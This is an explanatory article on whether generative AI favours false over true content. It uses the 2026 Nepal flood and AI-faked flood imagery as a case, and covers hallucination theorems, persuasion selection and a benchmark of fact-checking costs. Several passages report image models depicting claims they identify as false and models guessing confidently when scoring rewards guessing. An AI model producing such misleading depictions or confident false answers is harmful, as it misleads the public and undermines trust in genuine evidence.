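# Generative AI and the imbalance between true and false content: how it works and what it does to public belief

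## The claim and its parts

Generative models are AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned from data. Much of this output presents the world as being a certain way. For example, a sentence may state how many people died in an earthquake, or a picture may show a street under water. Such output is a representation, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. Since these systems came into wide use around 2022, researchers, journalists and governments have disagreed about whether they give inaccurate representations an advantage over accurate ones, and about what happens to public belief if they do.

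### One flood, reported and invented

On the morning of 26 August 2026, a flood came down the Bhote Koshi and Trishuli rivers from the border between Nepal and China and struck places including the town of Trishuli Bazaar. Scientists took several days to explain it. According to Keating, McSweeney and colleagues (2026), in *What can – and cannot – be said*, the US Geological Survey first logged the shaking at 8:37 that morning as a magnitude 4.4 earthquake. Later that day the agency attributed it to a collapsing glacier, and satellite images then showed that the rock beneath the glacier had given way and taken the ice with it. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal flash flood kills at least 157, leaves nearly 400 missing* (2026) placed the avalanche on the Chinese side of the border, but a day later Dixit (2026), in *Central Nepal flood, the day after*, reported from satellite images that it had begun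 on Langtang Lirung, a mountain wholly inside Nepal. Seismometers in the United States and Germany had registered the event, according to ICIMOD, a research centre for the Himalayan region, and Sentinel Asia's *Flash Flood in Rasuwa District, Nepal on 26 August, 2026* (2026) lists maps that agencies in several countries made from at least four satellite systems.

Establishing the number of dead took months. Three weeks after the flood, Nepali Times' *Death toll rises in Nepal flood* (2026) reported 1,410 bodies recovered and 6,145 people missing, and the list of missing was still growing as municipalities sent in names. On 3 December the government declared 3,915 of the missing dead, which brought the toll to 5,366, excluding deaths on the Chinese side. According to IANS's *Nepal declares 3,915 missing persons dead following devastating August floods* (2026), local governments recommended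 the names to be declared dead, district committees decided on them, embassies supplied lists of foreigners, and the disaster authority twice gave the public seven days to object. Even so, *100 days after Nepal's deadly deluge* (Awale, 2026) reported that only 112 of the recovered bodies had a confirmed identity, and that nobody knew which tour groups had already crossed the border when the water came.

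Within a day, by 27 August, a pair of "before" and "after" images of the same flood was circulating on Facebook and Instagram. One post said they showed Trishuli Bazaar. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, ran both through OpenAI's checking tool, which found an invisible watermark that the company's image generator adds to its output. Making the images required that generator and a short written request.

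The comparison slightly overstates how hard it is to produce accurate content. A resident with a phone could film the river as easily as anyone could fake the footage, and Atkinson notes in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* that much of the footage online was authentic. Once the authorities had published the figure of 5,366, anybody could repeat it without effort. It is harder to find out what no single witness can see, such as the cause or the count, and someone inventing an account can skip that work.

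### The argument in its strongest form

The best-known popular version comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Speaking to Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he compared writing a truthful history of Rome with writing a fictional one. Scholars spend ten years learning Latin and Greek for the truthful history and then still have to ask whether an inscription was propaganda, while a fiction writer can use the first thing that comes to mind. He also argued that truth is complicated and often painful, while fiction can be as simple and pleasing as its author likes. In a world flooded with information, he concluded, "truth is bound to lose". He told the IMF (2024) much the same, adding that truth makes up only a very small part of all information.

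Ferrara (2026) extends this argument in *The Generative AI Paradox*. Generative models make convincing fakes cost almost nothing, so people can produce them in thousands of variants. Institutions that relied on a voice, a face or a receipt as proof must then pay for more checking. Eventually, societies may reasonably stop trusting digital evidence at all, with each side of a dispute pointing to plausible documents of its own.

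The full claim is that false content will multiply, persuade and spread until people doubt even genuine evidence and no longer hold facts in common. The argument for it is that there are far more ways to be wrong than right, and that generative models can produce wrong accounts with almost no effort, while establishing right ones takes as much work as before. Together, these make seven separate assertions.

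| Link | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A question has few accurate answers and very many inaccurate ones (the counting argument) | A sound way of counting that removes the imbalance |
| Cost of making | False content is cheaper to make than accurate content | Generative models that cut the cost of accurate content just as much |
| Checking cost | Establishing whether an item is accurate takes more time, money or computation than making it did (Brandolini's law, in its popular form) | Cheap checks that catch most false items |
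| Persuasion | False content persuades at least as well as true content | Experiments in which true content moves people further |
| Exposure | False content reaches people in quantity | Records of what people see in which it is a tiny share |
| Trust | Fakes weaken belief in genuine evidence | Steady belief in genuine recordings as fakes become common |
| Common facts | The public loses facts it used to share | Groups that agree on facts as much as they did before |

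### Why the end does not follow from the beginning

A person could accept the first three rows of this table and reject the rest without contradicting themselves. The Trishuli flood has endlessly many possible wrong death tolls, and almost none will ever occur to anyone. Most of those that somebody writes down will find no readers.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues most forcefully that cheaper production of misinformation need not lead to wider exposure. Misinformation, which is false or misleading content whether or not anyone means to deceive by it, was already abundant and free before generative models arrived, but the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small group of very active users, many of them strong partisans or people with low trust in institutions, accounted for most of the consumption. If demand sets the limit, extra supply changes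 little, because people have no more attention to give than before. Better-made fakes would also have limited effect, because people consume far more reliable content than misinformation. Simon and colleagues calculate from earlier work that generative AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, as they acknowledge, and it predates the image and video generators of 2026. Even so, the paper shows that a claim of wide exposure needs evidence beyond cheap production.

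In the American election of 2024, the links in the claim did not all hold. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans magician spent 20 minutes and one dollar making a fake recording of President Biden's voice for use in calls to voters. The recording was convincing enough to alarm the authorities, but nobody repeated the trick on that scale. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine, which the one-dollar figure does not include. AI did not drive the spread of two of the most widespread falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

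Ferrara describes two ways a society can fail: credulity, in which people believe convincing fabrications, and cynicism, in which they believe nothing, including true evidence. A cynical public is harder to fool with a fake, so the link about trust could hold in a country where the link about persuasion had failed. The link about trust might also hold where fakes are rare. To dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a politician needs an audience that knows such fakes are possible, but the audience need not have seen one. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the liar's dividend.

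The claim that the public is losing common facts also assumes that different groups come to believe different things or to trust different authorities. If one falsehood convinced everybody, people would still agree, though wrongly. Ferrara attributes the divergence to personalisation, arguing that propagandists could write a separate story for each small segment of the public and that corrections would miss the people who had seen the original. This mechanism is coherent, but the cases offered in support provide little evidence about whether whole publics are splitting. They show that a fake can defeat an office procedure, as when a Hong Kong employee transferred company money after a video meeting with fabricated colleagues.

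### How a generative model produces content

A language model learns from a very large body of text, which software first cuts into tokens: words or pieces of words. During training the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that does come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have scored a little higher. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a program picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

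P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the bar means "given". The terms describe only which words tend to follow which others, not whether the passage is true.

Models nonetheless answer many questions correctly, because the text they learn from largely records what people have found out. A model whose training text ended in June 2026 has no record of the August flood. If someone asks for the death toll without providing any other information, the model still assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including those that give a number. Further training, in which people or other programs rate the model's answers, can make "I don't know" more likely than a number, but it can't supply the death toll.

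Many image generators use a method called diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to millions of captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise so that the program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with the written request steering the estimate. Other generators predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts tokens. With either method, a request for a Nepali town after a flash flood produces an image that resembles pictures with similar captions. The real Trishuli Bazaar sits on a floodplain inside a bend of the river, and Thompson found that the terrain in the fake images did not match it. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* points out that in a generated video of a wave hitting a street, shared thousands of times, motorbikes appear and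 vanish and people seem to walk towards the water. A photograph can also mislead, but it records light from the scene.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate search system finds documents relevant to a request and gives passages from them to the model, which predicts its text based on those passages. The answer can then include events after the end of training and name its sources so that readers can look them up. But it also inherits the sources' errors. For example, a faithful summary of the news on the evening of 26 August might well have put the avalanche in China. The model can also misread a good document, and Ferrara observes that retrieval helps deceivers too, by letting them copy the style and internal details of a particular institution. Systems that act as agents can go further and download satellite images or run calculations themselves. This does part of the investigation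 and reduces the human effort needed, but people must still have launched the satellite and collected the names of the missing.

### Synthetic, false and deceptive

Discussions of AI and truth often treat "synthetic", "false" and "deceptive" as the same thing. Synthetic content is made wholly or largely by a generative model, so the term describes the content's origin. Content is false when it misrepresents the world. A person deceives others by presenting content to make them believe something the person knows is untrue. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive, and a deepfake is a synthetic image, audio clip or video that falsely depicts a real person or event.

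If a language model, given the disaster authority's notice of 3 December, writes that Nepal has declared 3,915 missing people dead, the sentence is synthetic but true. The Kathmandu Post's first report, written by people, was wrong about where the avalanche began, though it was not meant to mislead anyone. Genuine footage can also misinform as thoroughly as any deepfake. Nicholas (2026), in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, traced a clip said to show the Nepal flood, with more than 360,000 views, to a 2021 mudslide in Atami, Japan. Someone had reversed the clip and changed nothing else. Borkotoky (2026), in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, reports that fact-checkers reviewing that season's flood videos found that most of the fabrications were not machine-made.

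Whether a video is AI-generated is a separate question from whether its caption is true. One clip, captioned as footage of the Nepal flood, shows an elephant rescuing a man from floodwater. Borkotoky reports that a detection tool identified it as AI-generated, while Atkinson treats it as footage of a real incident in India. They agree that it was online weeks before the Nepal flood, so the caption is false in either case.

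A file can also become deceptive after it is made. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that a video of downtown San Francisco under water appeared on TikTok with a label identifying it as AI-generated, and that an account on X then posted it as real. The X post made a false claim about the city, but whether it was also a lie depends on what the person posting it knew.

The amount of AI-made content does not measure the amount of deception. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed every case of AI use in the 2024 elections collected by the magazine WIRED and judged half of them not deceptive. It also found that the deceptive half would have been cheap to produce without AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers one reason why many cases are not deceptive. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote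 their own side, because hidden fakes carry legal and reputational risks.

### What it would mean to share facts

The last link in the argument, which concerns shared factual ground, is the vaguest and needs a definition that a survey could test. Shared factual ground means the facts, and the ways of establishing facts, that most members of a public accept. It has three measurable parts.

The first part is agreement across groups, the chance that a random member of one group answers a factual question the same way as a random member of another. If p(k) and q(k) are the shares of the two groups that choose answer k, agreement is the sum of p(k) × q(k) over all answers. With two possible answers, and 90% of each group choosing the accurate one, agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If 90% of one group are right and 90% of the other are wrong, agreement between the groups falls to 0.18,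 but agreement within each group is still 0.82. If everyone guesses at random, agreement is 0.5 both between and within the groups. Comparing agreement between groups with agreement within them therefore helps show whether the public is divided or confused.

Accuracy needs its own measure, because two groups in which 90% believe the same falsehood also score 0.82. The correct answer also needs a date. Nicholas gave a figure of 160 confirmed deaths on 27 August, and someone who still quoted it in December was out of date, but not necessarily because of fake content.

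The remaining part is common sources, meaning the share of people in each group who would accept a correction from at least one source that the other group also accepts, such as a national disaster authority. Groups that agree today but trust no source in common have no means of settling their next dispute. Ferrara proposes several indicators of how well groups can settle such disputes, including how long a community takes to converge on whether an item is authentic, and how much widely seen media carries verifiable provenance, a record of where it came from and any changes made to it. Ferrara proposes these for research but gives no values for them, and a claim that generative models have eroded shared facts would also need comparable figures from before the models arrived.

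## Why there are more false descriptions than true ones

The argument that false descriptions outnumber true ones is centuries older than generative models. Montaigne wrote in his 1574 essay *Of liars* that if falsehood had only one face, as truth does, a listener could believe the opposite of whatever a liar said, but "the reverse of truth has a hundred thousand forms". He compared truth to the white of an archery target, which an archer can miss in a thousand ways and hit in only one.

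Montaigne credited the Pythagoreans, an ancient Greek school, with the idea that good is finite and evil infinite. Aristotle had cited them in the *Nicomachean Ethics* to support his remark that people can fail in many ways but succeed in only one. He was discussing virtue, which he located between excess and deficiency, rather than the truth of statements. But he added that because there are many ways to fail, missing a target is easy and hitting it is difficult, and modern versions of the counting argument rely on the same inference. That inference is doubtful even in archery, since a beginner and a champion have the same number of ways to miss a target, but the champion hits it far more often.

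### Five details and 100,000 reports

Suppose a short report of a flood gives five details: the river, the hour, the cause, the worst-hit town and the approximate number of dead. If each has ten possible values, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible reports, and all but one of them contain at least one error. A sixth detail with ten possible values would raise the total to a million, still with only one fully accurate report. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) suggest that among plausible everyday claims, such as who ate what, when, where and why, there are exponentially more incorrect ones than correct ones.

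Of the inaccurate reports, 59,049 have all five details wrong, and only 45 have exactly one wrong (five details with nine wrong values each). A reader who knows a little about the flood would immediately reject most of the reports with five errors but might accept one of the 45.

The size of the imbalance also depends on how the reports are counted. If each detail has two possible values instead of ten, there are 31 inaccurate reports for one accurate one. If each detail has ten possible values but can also be left out, it has eleven options, and there are 161,051 possible reports. Of these, 32 contain no error, including a blank one, so inaccurate reports outnumber them by about 5,000 to one. Vague descriptions are also easier to get right, so the imbalance applies to detailed descriptions and grows as they become more detailed. Three weeks after the Nepal flood, "more than a thousand dead"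 was already true, but the official toll of 5,366 did not exist until December.

### How much a speaker has to know

Information theory measures this imbalance in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Stating a stranger's birthday correctly takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a person would need eight or nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find the date. Stating it wrongly takes almost no knowledge. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, a guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so someone who knows nothing will be wrong 99.7% of the time. To be certain of being wrong, a speaker needs to know only one date that is not the birthday, which is log₂(365/364), or about 0.004 bits. Making the flood report completely accurate takes 16.6 bits.

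Montaigne's wish comes true for yes-or-no questions. A speaker must know the true answer, which is one full bit of information, to be sure of giving a false one, and a listener who knows that the speaker always lies can recover the truth by reversing the answer. When the question asks for a date and has 365 possible answers, the same listener can rule out only the date the speaker gives.

Accurate knowledge also takes up memory. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a system that has to store facts with no pattern, such as phone numbers, and then rate how likely any plausible claim is to be one of those facts. They prove that when facts are very rare among plausible claims, the minimum memory per fact depends on how sharply the ratings separate facts from non-facts. In the simplest case, the system accepts every fact and, by mistake, a share ε of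 the non-facts. It then needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits if ε is 1%, 10 bits if it is 0.1%, and more as ε approaches zero.

A system with too little memory must make errors. Guo and Li show that, under the usual measure of prediction error, the best use of scarce memory is to rate all the facts highly and some of the non-facts just as highly. They observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger models tuned on real book numbers. Their setting is idealised, since it leaves out everything a model could infer from patterns. Still, it offers a reason why a model can state false details with full confidence, and why letting it look facts up helps.

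### A lower bound on a model's errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the counting argument into a theorem about language models, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published a later version in *Nature*. A hallucination, in their sense, is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. The theorem concerns base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. It reads:

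err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and V is the set of plausible texts that do not. |E| and |V| are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" belongs to V.
- err is the probability that the model generates a text from E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on a separate test called "Is it valid?". Half the test items are accurate texts from the source of the training data, and half come from E, with every false text equally likely. The model's own probabilities supply the answers: a text with a probability above 1/|E| counts as "valid" and any other text as "error".
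- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training source.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise models' error rates.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model generates any false text above the threshold with a probability greater than 1/|E|, while that text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mistakes on the test are accurate texts that the model rated too low. If their total probability in the training source is b, they add b/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model must give texts below the threshold a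 total probability of at least b − δ. Accurate texts account for very little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on false texts. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

A version of the theorem for questions and answers uses the ratio of valid to wrong responses to each question, |V|/|E|. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.0055. If err_iiv is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, then err is at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.0055 − 0.02 = 0.1745, which means that more than 17% of the model's responses are wrong.

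If there were as many valid responses as wrong ones, |V|/|E| would be 1, and the same calculation would give 0.20 − 1 − 0.02 = −0.82. A probability can't be negative, so this result constrains nothing. A worse test result would not change that, because 2·err_iiv can never exceed 1 + δ.

Models can still fail on questions with few possible answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a question has one right answer out of C choices and the model cannot decline to answer, its error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate that any model of the same family can reach on a test of separating right answers from wrong ones. The multiplier is 1 when C is 2 and 1.995 when C is 365, so going from one wrong answer to 364 at most doubles the minimum error rate for a given test result. How well the model can separate right answers from wrong ones matters much more. Kalai and colleagues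 give the example of an older kind of language model that used only the previous two words as context. Such a model has too little context to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun lies further back. It errs at least half the time, although only one wrong answer is available.

The bound allows a model to make few errors if its δ is large. For example, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because its probabilities are far from those of the training source. When δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and the first stage of training tends to make such corrections, which reduce δ. An inaccurate model can also have a small δ, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

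All of this concerns unintended errors. When someone asks a model to invent a flood, the falsehood comes from the request, not from a statistical limit on prediction, and neither err_iiv nor δ helps to estimate how often people will make such requests.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the training data provide an estimate of how often a base model will err. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

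err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. How close the guarantee comes to 20% depends on N. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates, the middle two terms take off about one percentage point. With a million examples they take off twelve, which leaves a guarantee of less than 8% even before δ.

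The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the right answers for those missing facts as if they were drawn at random after training, because training cannot depend on answers that were not in the data. The model's probabilities therefore separate the right answer from the wrong ones no better than chance.

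This theory fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears in the data many times, while an ordinary person's date of birth may appear only in an obituary. Models also became notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, which the theory explains less well because authors and libraries repeat real titles in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing such titles, and the memory limits in Guo and Li's work are one possible reason. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by deliberately miscalibrating models so that more probability went to facts the models had learned well, and the models hallucinated less.

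Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, because later stages of training can make a model less calibrated and teach it to decline to answer. They compared two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost all of them and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, it got 76.7% wrong, even though the number of possible wrong answers had not changed.

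The comparison also shows why developers may prefer a model that guesses, since o4-mini scores higher on the share of questions answered correctly. If a test deducted one point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 50%. With a three-point deduction, the threshold would be 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such penalties in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains.

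### A true negation for every falsehood

One objection to the counting argument comes from elementary logic: exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. For example, "The avalanche began in China" is false, so "The avalanche did not begin in China" is true. If every statement is paired with its negation, exactly half of all statements are true. Montaigne's hundred thousand forms of falsehood therefore have a hundred thousand true negations.

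The imbalance reappears among statements of equal precision. If a question has N possible answers, m/N of the statements that narrow them down to m include the true one. For a person's birthday, this means that 1 in 365 statements naming a single date is true, 1 in 5 naming a set of 73 dates is true, and 364 in 365 ruling out a single date are true. In general, 1/2ᵇ of the statements that carry b bits of information are true. Negations restore the balance between truth and falsehood only because most of them tell a listener almost nothing, such as that the avalanche did not begin in a particular place.

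The counting argument therefore holds for specific answers to open questions, but not for questions with only two possible answers. Many public disputes are of the second kind, such as whether a recording is genuine or whether a minister took a bribe.

### From counting to probability

Even where false answers vastly outnumber true ones, their number does not determine how often people or models give them. Suppose a reporter has a 95% chance of getting each of the five details of the flood right, and that errors in different details are independent. The whole report then has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being right, although 99,999 of the 100,000 possible reports are wrong. If the chance for each detail is 99%, the chance for the whole report is 95%. Someone who filled in the details at random would be right, on average, once in 100,000 attempts.

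The same holds when the number of possible errors is infinite. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the total probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes. This is consistent with earlier proofs that, in certain settings, any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, which journalists and others took to mean that nothing could stop hallucinations. Suppose, for example, that people ask question number k with a probability of 1/2ᵏ and that a model fails on every question after the twentieth. It fails on infinitely many questions, but less than once in a million uses. The proof establishes what is possible in principle and does not measure any existing model.

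Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out assumptions under which counts of true and false statements do translate into probabilities. They build on a framework by Kalai and Vempala in which true statements are rare among possible ones and nothing distinguishes truths from falsehoods outside the training data, so every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If at most K statements are true and |U| statements are missing from the training data, any given missing statement is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements will therefore mostly produce false ones, and if it concentrates that probability on a single new statement, that statement will almost certainly be false. More training data cannot eliminate these errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

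The counting argument depends mostly on the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from falsehoods, which is false for anyone who investigates. For example, a satellite image that shows a missing slab of rock makes one cause of a flood much more likely than another. Kalai and Vempala limit their result to arbitrary facts and exclude those that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on whether outputs are true may reduce hallucination even while a model continues to say new things. The counting argument applies well to someone guessing without information, but not necessarily to a reporter or a model with access to evidence.

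A large number of possible falsehoods can help people find the truth, because independent witnesses who describe what happened will agree, while people who guess will give different accounts. Two people who each make up a flood report at random would produce the same one about once in 100,000 tries. Montaigne observed that men who told each listener a different story to please him got into trouble when the listeners compared what they had heard.

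Kalai and colleagues applied a similar check to language models. They had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold its answer if the two responses were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Such a check works less well when the same error is likely to recur. A model may well repeat a misconception that is common in its training data, and people who copy the same rumour agree even though they are not independent sources.

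### A falsehood that fits the record

A deceiver needs only one of the 99,999 false reports, but it must serve the purpose and not contradict what the audience already knows. Public knowledge quickly reduces the choice. If people already know two of the five details of the flood, the deceiver can choose from 999 false reports. If they know four, only nine are left.

In her 1967 essay *Truth and Politics*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt compared an ordinary lie to a hole in a fabric. Facts occur in a context, she wrote, and historians can spot a lie where it does not match its surroundings. Montaigne gives an example. After the Duke of Milan executed a secret envoy of King Francis I of France, he sent an ambassador, Francesco Taverna, to explain. Taverna insisted that the duke had taken the man for a private person. The king asked why, then, the execution had taken place at night. Taverna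 answered that the duke, out of respect for the king, would not have wanted to do it by day, which revealed that the duke had known the man was the king's envoy.

When there is little evidence about an event, as in the first hours after a disaster, deceivers can give more false accounts without being contradicted. Until satellite images of the Nepal avalanche arrived, hardly anyone could have contradicted a false account of where it began.

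A deceiver can also try to replace the record itself. Arendt worried about political lies so big that the liar has to rearrange the whole context, until the false version fits as well as the facts once did. But she also thought that the unlimited number of possible lies defeats people who rely on it, because they keep adjusting their story to new circumstances and cannot hold on to any version.

### Choosing from a larger set

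Arendt's essay also contains an early form of a better argument for why falsehood has an advantage, one that doesn't assume anyone is guessing at random. Facts are often unexpected or unwelcome, and a truthful speaker has to report them anyway. A liar can shape "facts" to fit what an audience hopes for or expects, and so often sounds more plausible.

The true statements a speaker could make are a subset of all the statements the speaker could make. The most appealing statement overall is therefore at least as appealing as the most appealing true one. This holds for any fixed measure of appeal, such as how many people believe a statement or how many share it.

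The benefit of choosing from the larger set depends on how much appeal varies. Suppose each item's appeal is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of 10 draws is about 1.54, the best of 100 about 2.51 and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. A speaker who can choose from 10 truths and 90 falsehoods therefore gains almost one standard deviation over a speaker who sticks to the 10 truths. With 100 truths and 900 falsehoods, the gain shrinks to 0.73, because a speaker with many truths to choose from already gets much of the benefit of selection.

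The basic inequality guarantees only that a speaker who is free to lie can do no worse than one who must tell the truth, and the gain may be zero. The figures for the normal distribution depend on further assumptions, including that true and false items are equally appealing on average. If falsehoods lose one point of appeal because they clash with what people know, the best of 900 falsehoods averages about 2.2, which is less than the average for the best of 100 truths. A speaker who is free to lie would then choose a truth more often than not.

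The figures also depend on the draws being independent, but a thousand versions of one rumour will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two items is 0.75, the best of 1,000 averages 1.62, hardly more than the best of 10 independent items. The shape of the distribution matters as well, because extra candidates soon stop helping if appeal has a ceiling.

To benefit from selection, a speaker must also be able to tell which item will appeal most. If the speaker's estimates correlate at 0.5 with the items' actual appeal, choosing from 1,000 independent items again yields an average appeal of only 1.62. A generative model can easily supply 1,000 candidates, but someone still has to find out which one works on the intended audience.

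Finally, the argument assumes that a statement's appeal doesn't depend on who makes it. Montaigne knew many people who wanted a reputation for clever lying, and remarked that once they had it, their lies no longer worked. Listeners who know that a speaker is free to say anything have reason to distrust all of it, including the parts that are true. This distrust could outweigh the advantage of having more statements to choose from, so only experiments can show whether the freedom to lie makes an AI system more persuasive.

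## What it costs to make false content and to check it

A speaker who is free to lie has more statements to choose from, but each one still costs something to write or illustrate. An accurate report costs more because somebody must first find out what happened. If finding out costs F and writing or illustrating the report costs W, an accurate report costs F + W and an invented one costs only W.

Suppose finding the facts for a report costs $1,000, writing it costs $100, and a generative model cuts the writing cost to $1. An accurate report used to cost 11 times as much as an invented one and now costs about 1,000 times as much, although the model saves $99 on each. A newsroom with $10,000 can still pay for only nine accurate reports, while someone with the same budget can now produce 10,000 invented ones instead of 100.

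Most accurate content repeats existing findings, though. If 1,000 outlets repeat one finding, each outlet's share of F is $1. The model then cuts the cost of an accurate report from $101 to $2, and the cost of an invented one from $100 to $1. Cheaper writing helps people who pass on established facts almost as much as it helps liars.

Much of the saving has gone to ordinary business writing. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI-generated text in June 2026, about double the share a year earlier. The figure comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting such text. Like text generators, image generators can produce content whether or not it is accurate. *False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial models identified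 every claim in a test as false when asked, yet one depicted the claims as real in response to 77% of requests and the other in response to 56%.

### How far AI cuts the cost of finding out

Checking a claim can mean looking up what somebody has already recorded, and AI has made this much cheaper. A model with access to a search engine can run several searches, read the results and compare them for a few cents. It can also sort large collections of text. In *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) describe work by Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche that compared a language model's analysis of the narratives in a European disinformation case with an analysis by hand. The two agreed well, although the model tended to be too literal and not specific enough.

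Finding out what is true can also require creating a new record, and AI saves less work there. A model could have removed duplicates from the lists of people missing after the Nepal flood, but it could not have added a name that nobody had reported.

Cheap fakes can also make institutions do more checking. When forging a document cost more than the forgery could earn, a clerk could accept one that looked plausible. Now the clerk has to phone someone to verify it, even though the call costs no more than before. Ferrara calls this added expense an "epistemic tax" and argues that it falls on honest transactions too, but does not estimate its size.

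### Brandolini's law in cents

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, or roughly ten times as much. He had been reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's book on the psychology of judgement, just before he watched a television talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. The proposal, now called Brandolini's law, was a quip. Brandolini had not measured the difference, and he didn't specify a unit of energy or define what counts as a refutation.

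*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of writing misleading news articles with the cost of checking them. Seven language models wrote articles on 60 topics taken from real coverage in health, politics, finance and three other fields. The models invented the stories for half of the 5,880 articles and altered genuine ones for the other half. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, then checked the claims in the articles and the people and organisations they named. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4. In this test, the ratio was close to Brandolini's guess that refuting false claims takes about ten times as much effort as producing them.

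| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |

The ratio of checking cost to writing cost runs from 3.6 to 169. This range reflects the price of the model that wrote the article far more than the difficulty of checking the lies, since writing costs vary by a factor of 33 and checking costs by a factor of only 1.4. The two cheapest models produced the articles that cost the most to check, so by this measure, using a cheaper model did not make the false content less effective.

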